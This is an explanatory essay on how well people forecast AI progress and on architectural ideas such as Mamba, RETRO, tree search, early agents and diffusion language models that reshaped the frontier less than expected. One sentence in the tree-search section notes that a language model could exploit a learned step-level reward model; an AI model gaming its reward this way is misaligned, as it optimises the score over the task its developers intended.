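The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked published AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2016 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061. By 2022, after GPT-3 but before ChatGPT, that date had moved only one year, to 2060. By the autumn of 2023, little more than a year later, it had moved another 13 years, to 2047.

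ChatGPT was probably one cause of this shift, but GPT-4 also came out between the last two surveys, and the 2023 survey covered a wider group of researchers. The wording of the question affected the answers more than the year did. When the surveys asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2164 in the earlier survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey.

Short-term forecasts improved as people collected more data. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030:

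| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics (%) | 2 (24 after o3) | 40 | 40.7 |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human baseline = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software issues (%) | 55 (72 after o3) | 88 | 80.9 |
| OSWorld, computer use (%) | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 |
| Cybench, hacking contests (%) | 35 | 62 | 82 |
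| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem (%) | about 0.4 | 2 | about 0.6 |

The forecasters were nearly exact on two benchmarks and within 20 points on the others, but they underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure. Many of them expected revenue to double or triple, however, and it grew 4.8-fold even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion.

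The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has expected slower progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the great majority of forecasts fall far short of what heads of AI companies have warned about. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a very hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of only 15 problems, and that earlier models had together solved three of them.

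The panel's next forecast had a similar result. In April and May 2026, experts predicted that by the end of the year, the longest software task a model could complete 80% of the time would be one that takes a person 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

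Very hard benchmarks also became saturated faster. MATH took about three years, with scores rising from 6.9% in 2021 to over 90% in September 2024, when o1 was tested on a sample of it. Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of its research-level problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Greg Burnham had already argued in May 2026, in a newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI in math* page, that new reasoning benchmarks would have to give up at least one convenient property, such as short tasks or easy grading.

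One forecast based on a simple trend held up well. The institute measures predictions by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081, and models were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, models would match superforecasters in $0.020/0.016 = 1.25$ years, so *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected parity in late 2026. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the institute said in July 2026 that AI agents had probably reached parity. "Parity" here means only that the test could not detect a difference between the two groups.

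### Forecasts that ran too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, describes AI systems that automate programming and then become superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. They judged most qualitative predictions to be on schedule. At 65% of the predicted pace, the events that the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Their timelines nevertheless became slightly shorter in the months after the grading, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

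Predictions by well-known people have often failed outright. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists four settled misses. Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. For 2025, Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code, Elon Musk expected it to be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman expected agents to join the workforce. The site collects the most publicized predictions, so its list is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Its verdict on Altman is also debatable, since programmers did start using agents for real work that year.

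Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. He found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and experts somewhat less, and that his own March 2025 forecasts had also underestimated it.

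Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), underestimated some changes and overestimated others. He expected AI to play the board game Diplomacy at an expert level in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most human players in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate ideological territories, and nothing that drastic has happened. He expected the largest training run by 2024 to use about $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, close to the $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ that Meta used for Llama 3.1. He also expected companies to turn from building ever larger models to fine-tuning and distilling existing ones.

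### Why loss was easier to predict than abilities

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss very accurately, while professional forecasters were off by almost 40 points on the MATH benchmark. Loss is easier to predict because it is an average over a huge number of tokens, so a sudden gain in one skill barely affects it. OpenAI also knew how it would train GPT-4. Anyone predicting the best score on a benchmark has to guess which new methods people will invent and how a lower loss will change the score.

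Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that the second problem could be impossible to solve for some tasks. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. For example, GPT-3 and Chinchilla both failed at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but the largest version of PaLM beat chance, even though it reads from left to right like GPT-3.

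Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump often comes from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, its score is

$$P(\text{exact match}) = p^{10}$$

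Now suppose that each tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate per token:

| Compute | Accuracy per token, $p$ | Average correct tokens out of 10 | Exact match, $p^{10}$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.750 | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 0.875 | 8.8 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 0.938 | 9.4 | 52 |
| 10,000 | 0.969 | 9.7 | 73 |

The model improves steadily with size, but a 100-question test would probably show a score of zero for the smallest version and a sudden rise at larger sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-bench appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple choice. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the sharp jumps became smooth curves.

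Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact match can hide gradual progress. The jump still matters even if the underlying curve is smooth, because a sum with nine correct digits out of ten is wrong. Schaeffer's result matters most for forecasting, because someone who measures $p$ in small models can predict the later rise in exact matches, much as OpenAI predicted GPT-4's programming score.

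Later work suggests that the choice of measure explains many jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models stayed at chance on tests such as MMLU until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother measures. Schaeffer and other colleagues (2024) found another difficulty with multiple-choice tests, where a model can give the right answer a higher probability than before and still choose a wrong one whose probability has risen more. Snell and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuning to make abilities appear in smaller models, and could sometimes use the results to predict whether an ability would appear with up to four times as much compute.

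### The jumps ranked by surprise

The table lists the jumps from the smallest technical surprise to the largest. Few had numerical forecasts, so the order is partly a matter of judgment.

| Jump | Technical surprise | Surprise at public uptake |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Small: OpenAI had published the main method eight months earlier | Very large |
| GPT-4 | Small for loss, moderate for exam scores | No good forecast to compare |
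| Agents, 2025–26 | Moderate: most results at or above the median forecasts | Large: revenue almost twice the forecast |
| GPT-3 | Moderate: loss followed the scaling law, but nobody had forecast its few-shot scores | Moderate: few expected people to find prompting useful |
| Mathematical reasoning, 2022–25 | Very large: MATH and Olympiad gold both came years early | No good forecast to compare |

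ChatGPT is at opposite ends of the two rankings. In May 2022 Gwern Branwen, who had been right about scaling, predicted that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let people use their models directly. He later added a note to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* calling this his most important wrong prediction. He thought nobody could have foreseen how popular a somewhat improved InstructGPT on a convenient website would become, partly because ordinary people don't know in advance what will convince them.

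## Which expected advances did not reshape the frontier?

Several ideas have changed the best language models less, or later, than experts expected. Developers adopted Mamba and built-in retrieval only partly and in altered forms. Agent programs became useful about two years later than expected, after developers had trained models for them. No leading reasoning model is known to depend on tree search or step-level rewards, and diffusion language models are still unproven at the frontier.

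An idea belongs on this list if someone prominent predicted in writing that it would matter, but leading models did not come to depend on it in the form or at the time predicted. Trillion-parameter dense models would also qualify, but mixtures of experts took their place. Common explanations are that the idea works less well in large models, that it is poorly suited to existing chips and software, or that ordinary scaling removes the need for it.

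### Mamba and the replacement of attention

Attention requires computation that grows with the square of a text's length, and its stored keys and values take up more memory with every token. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) proposed a backbone for general-purpose models that replaces attention with a fixed-size state. Its computation grows in proportion to the text's length, and the memory it needs to generate text stays constant. They reported that Mamba generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size, and that a version with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice as large.

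In simplified form, each part of the state $h$ changes with the input $x_t$ and produces an output $y_t$ like this:

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t x_t \qquad y_t = c_t h_t$$

Earlier models of this kind, called state space models, used the same $a$, $b$ and $c$ at every position, so they could not treat an important word differently from filler. Mamba computes them from the current token. If $a_t$ is near 1 and $b_t$ near 0, the token barely changes the state. If $a_t$ is near 0, the state loses most of what came before. This selectivity ruled out the usual fast way of training state space models, so Gu and Dao wrote a program that computes the recurrence in parallel and keeps the state in the processor's fastest memory.

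Models with a fixed-size state are weak at exact recall. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proved that the fixed size limits the length of text such a model can copy, whereas even a two-layer transformer can copy very long texts. In the paper's tests, pretrained transformers were also far better at retrieving information from the prompt.

Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) ran the best controlled comparison, in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, training models with about 8 billion parameters on the same data at Nvidia. The state of their Mamba-2 model, an improved version of Mamba, contains about 59 million numbers, which is as many as their transformer stores after 224 tokens. After 1.1 trillion training tokens, Mamba-2 scored 29.2% and the transformer 46.3% on MMLU, a set of academic exam questions, with five examples provided. After 3.5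 trillion, the scores were 48.7% and 50.1%, and Mamba-2 was ahead on the other standard tests. But it had trouble looking up a number in a long phone book, however much text it had trained on.

Waleffe and colleagues removed most of the problem with a mixed design of 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 feed-forward layers. Their model beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points, and they predicted that it could generate text up to eight times as fast. An extended version found phone numbers without error in lists of more than 150,000 tokens, although some questions that drew on several documents remained difficult.

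Open developers have since followed this approach, mostly with other recurrent layers. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, classified 58 model releases by how they handle context:

| Period | Releases | Hybrid designs |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 6 | 0 |
| 2024–2025 | 25 | 9 |
| January to September 2026 | 27 | 17 |

The table also counts models that mix two kinds of attention as hybrids, so it overstates how widely recurrent layers are used. Five of the eleven strong open-weight models that Tan and colleagues compared in September 2026 use recurrent layers. These five, which include Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen3.8, typically have three recurrent layers for every attention layer. None of them uses Mamba itself, though Nvidia does in Nemotron 3 Super, which *HydraHead* (2026) cites as a hybrid. All eleven models kept some way to look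 up individual earlier tokens.

Poor recall is the best explanation for why Mamba did not replace attention. The original Mamba used hardware inefficiently and trained almost three times as slowly as Mamba-2 in Nvidia's tests, but better algorithms largely solved this problem. Attention also came to need less memory, for example through DeepSeek's compressed storage of keys and values, which made a replacement less urgent. The Chinese company MiniMax went back from a recurrent hybrid to full attention, then tried sparse attention. Long agent runs have again increased the demand for models that handle long contexts with less memory and compute, and *Priming* (2026) reports growing use of hybrids for these runs.

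### Retrieval built into pretraining

A language model normally has to store facts in its parameters. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021), DeepMind researchers proposed keeping much of this knowledge in a database instead. Their model, RETRO, works in four steps:

1. It divides the text into chunks of 64 tokens.
2. BERT turns each chunk into a vector, and a search program finds the database passages with the most similar vectors.
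3. A small network encodes those passages together with the text that followed them in their original documents.
4. Extra attention layers let the model use this information as it predicts the next chunk.

RETRO had 7.5 billion parameters and could search a database of about 1.75 trillion tokens. On the Pile, a varied collection of text, it performed comparably to GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 with what Borgeaud and colleagues described as 25 times fewer parameters. But the comparison measured text prediction, where a model that can search its training data benefits more if test passages also appear in that data. On one Wikipedia test, perplexity fell from 23.0 without retrieval to 19.0 with a Wikipedia database and 3.9 with the full one, and the researchers attributed part of that last drop to overlap. Overlap can't explain the whole gain, because RETRO also did better on Wikipedia articles written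 after its data was collected. Retrieval did not help with mathematics.

Wang, Ping and colleagues at Nvidia asked whether retrieval should become standard in *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023). They rebuilt RETRO with up to 9.5 billion parameters, because DeepMind had released neither its code nor its trained models. Their version beat an ordinary GPT model on knowledge-intensive tasks and did about as well on others. They called pretraining with retrieval a promising direction for future foundation models.

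RETRO's advantage held steady from 150 million to 7 billion parameters, so these results don't show that the idea gets worse with scale. However, nobody has published a test at the size of GPT-3. RETRO was also difficult to use in practice. Its full index took up 93 terabytes, roughly 6,000 times as much as the model's parameters at two bytes each. Searching during training was too slow, so DeepMind had to find all the matching passages in advance.

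Search as a tool was an easier way to get the same benefit. An assistant can write a query when it needs one and read the results as ordinary text, while RETRO retrieves passages for every chunk, whether or not they help. A developer can also add search after pretraining and replace the search engine without changing the model. Even in its specialty, RETRO trailed some other systems, answering 45.5% of the factual questions in Natural Questions correctly, compared with 51.4% for a system fine-tuned to read retrieved passages. The most plausible explanation is that larger models with tools removed much of the need for RETRO, and its awkward infrastructure gave developers another reason not to use it.

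The idea of having models search a store of text has partly returned. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) studies how searching the pretraining data can substitute for training compute. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) uses models of up to 3 billion parameters to fit scaling laws for dividing text between training and a searchable store.

DeepSeek went further and put a different kind of lookup into a released model. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) argues that transformers waste several layers on recognising familiar phrases such as "Diana, Princess of Wales". Its method, Engram, uses the last few tokens to calculate an address in a table of learned vectors. A gate then reduces the influence of a retrieved vector that doesn't fit the context. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model has 196 billion Engram parameters. *Let the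 Gate Decide* (2026) describes a Qwen model with a similar memory.

Engram avoids RETRO's slow search because the addresses of its vectors depend only on the tokens. The computer can fetch the vectors from ordinary memory while the processor works on an earlier layer. But Engram's table contains learned numbers rather than documents, so a developer can't update its facts by adding new text.

### Tree search and step-level rewards

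OpenAI disclosed so little about o1 that outsiders mostly had to guess how it worked. Many suspected that it used tree search, which had helped DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero master board games, or a reward model that scores each reasoning step. OpenAI had used such a reward model in *Let's Verify Step by Step* to choose among finished solutions. DeepSeek tried both methods early in its work on R1.

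In Monte Carlo tree search, a program treats a partial solution like a position in a game. The language model proposes several next steps, and a second network, the value model, estimates how likely each one is to lead to a correct answer. The program explores the promising branches further and revises its estimates as it goes. DeepSeek had its model mark reasoning steps with tags, then trained both networks on the solutions the search produced, and repeated the process.

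*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons why DeepSeek's attempt at tree search failed. The first is that a text can continue in far more ways than a chess game. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, which gives about 43,000 sequences of three moves, while GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $10^{14}$ sequences of three tokens. The second is that DeepSeek found it hard to train a value model good enough to narrow the choice, and poor estimates misdirected the search. The model therefore did not keep improving through its own searches.

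Step-level rewards had other problems. Unlike a chess move, a step of general reasoning has no clear end, and it is hard to judge whether an unfinished step is correct. The language model could also exploit a learned reward model, which then needed retraining. DeepSeek avoided these problems in R1-Zero by checking only the final answer.

This is good evidence that leading performance did not require either method, but weaker evidence that they can't work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) points out that DeepSeek did not say whether it tried them before or after R1-Zero, so it is unclear how much R1-Zero's success influenced its decision to drop them. DeepSeek said that tree search can improve answers when a good value model already exists. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses tree search in training to explore more solutions and give credit to individual steps, but its model has only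 1.5 billion parameters. For now, the best explanation is that DeepSeek's versions scaled badly and a simpler method worked.

### The agent programs and plugins of 2023

AutoGPT appeared in spring 2023 and attracted enormous attention. It prompted GPT-4 to divide a goal into tasks, carry one out, read the result and choose the next. The same spring, OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT. OpenAI said in *ChatGPT plugins* that they would help the model find current information, run computations and use other companies' services. Users could turn on up to three at a time, according to MIT Sloan, and ChatGPT chose when to call them.

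AutoGPT's basic loop was sound, and coding agents still use one much like it. But the program often repeated itself or lost track of its goal. GPT-4's time horizon was a few minutes, and even its longer-context version could hold only about eight tool results of 4,000 tokens each.

More capable chat models alone would probably not have fixed this, since in Moonshot's tests even the much newer Qwen3-235B did worse when it worked as an agent than when it wrote a single fix. The idea came too early for the models available at the time. It became reliable enough for commercial products in 2025, once developers were training models on long runs of tool calls.

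Plugins are a different case, because OpenAI replaced them without giving up on tools. Users could not start new plugin conversations after 19 March 2024 and could continue old ones only until 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. In a statement quoted by KnowTechie, OpenAI said the reason was the popularity of GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT. It also said that GPTs could do everything plugins could, according to Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins*. This suggests that the main problem was how plugins were packaged. Timms (2026), in *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*, reports that apps and connectors later replaced GPTs, and that OpenAI revived the plugins name in July 2026 for a directory of apps and skills.

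### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model can write many tokens at once. The most common kind learns to recover tokens hidden from a text, with the hidden share varying randomly from almost none to all. To write, it starts with only blanks, predicts them all, keeps the predictions it is most confident about, and repeats this for the remaining blanks. But tokens chosen in the same step may not fit together. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" are both plausible, the model could write "New Angeles".

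The attraction of diffusion language models is speed. Writing one token at a time leaves much of a processor idle while it loads parameters from memory. An Nvidia H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to load one byte. With eight users, ordinary generation does only about eight operations per byte, but a diffusion model that fills 32 blanks at once for each user does about 256. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites claims of about 2.5 times the usual speed for open-weight models and up to ten times for commercial ones. A company that already serves hundreds of users together on each processor should gain less.

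The main objection has been the cost of training. A 2025 study found that diffusion models needed 16 times as much compute as ordinary ones to predict text equally well. Wang, He and their colleagues trained about 1,700 models to check this:

| Design and scoring | Compute relative to an ordinary model |
|---|---|
| Whole text, average over random writing orders | 17.8 |
| Same models, scored in the order they would write | 12.8 |
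| Blocks of 32 tokens | 7.8 |
| Blocks of 16 tokens | 6.3 |
| Blocks of 8 tokens | 4.6 |
| Blocks of 4 tokens | 3.0 |

The first improvement came only from fairer scoring, because the older method tested models on writing orders they never use. The block models write blocks from left to right and fill in blanks within each block. They also use a network design that needs less compute. Smaller blocks save training compute partly by making the model more like an ordinary left-to-right model, which also reduces how much it can write in parallel.

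These figures apply to runs of $10^{20}$ FLOP, about 1/30,000 of DeepSeek-V3's training compute. If the factor of 7.8 held at DeepSeek-V3's scale, it would add about $38 million to the $5.6 million cost of its final run. The extra cost could still pay off for a model that serves enough users.

Developers have begun to build larger diffusion language models. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) tested models of up to 10 billion parameters that replace tokens with random ones instead of blanks. This kind needed more parameters but less text for efficient training, which could help if good text becomes scarce.

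The compute needed for training explains the slow adoption of diffusion language models better than hardware does, since generating tokens in parallel uses processors well. Early diffusion models fit existing software badly because they could not reuse stored keys and values as ordinary transformers do, but generating text in blocks largely solves this. Ordinary models have also become faster by using fewer active parameters and predicting several tokens at once. The larger diffusion models are too recent to tell whether the idea has failed or is only late.

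### Unannounced use by closed developers

Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models and published experiments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could be using recurrent layers or a lookup memory in their models, or tree search to produce training data, without outsiders knowing. OpenAI acknowledged some use of recurrent depth, an older idea, in GPT-6 Astra only after a news site reported it.
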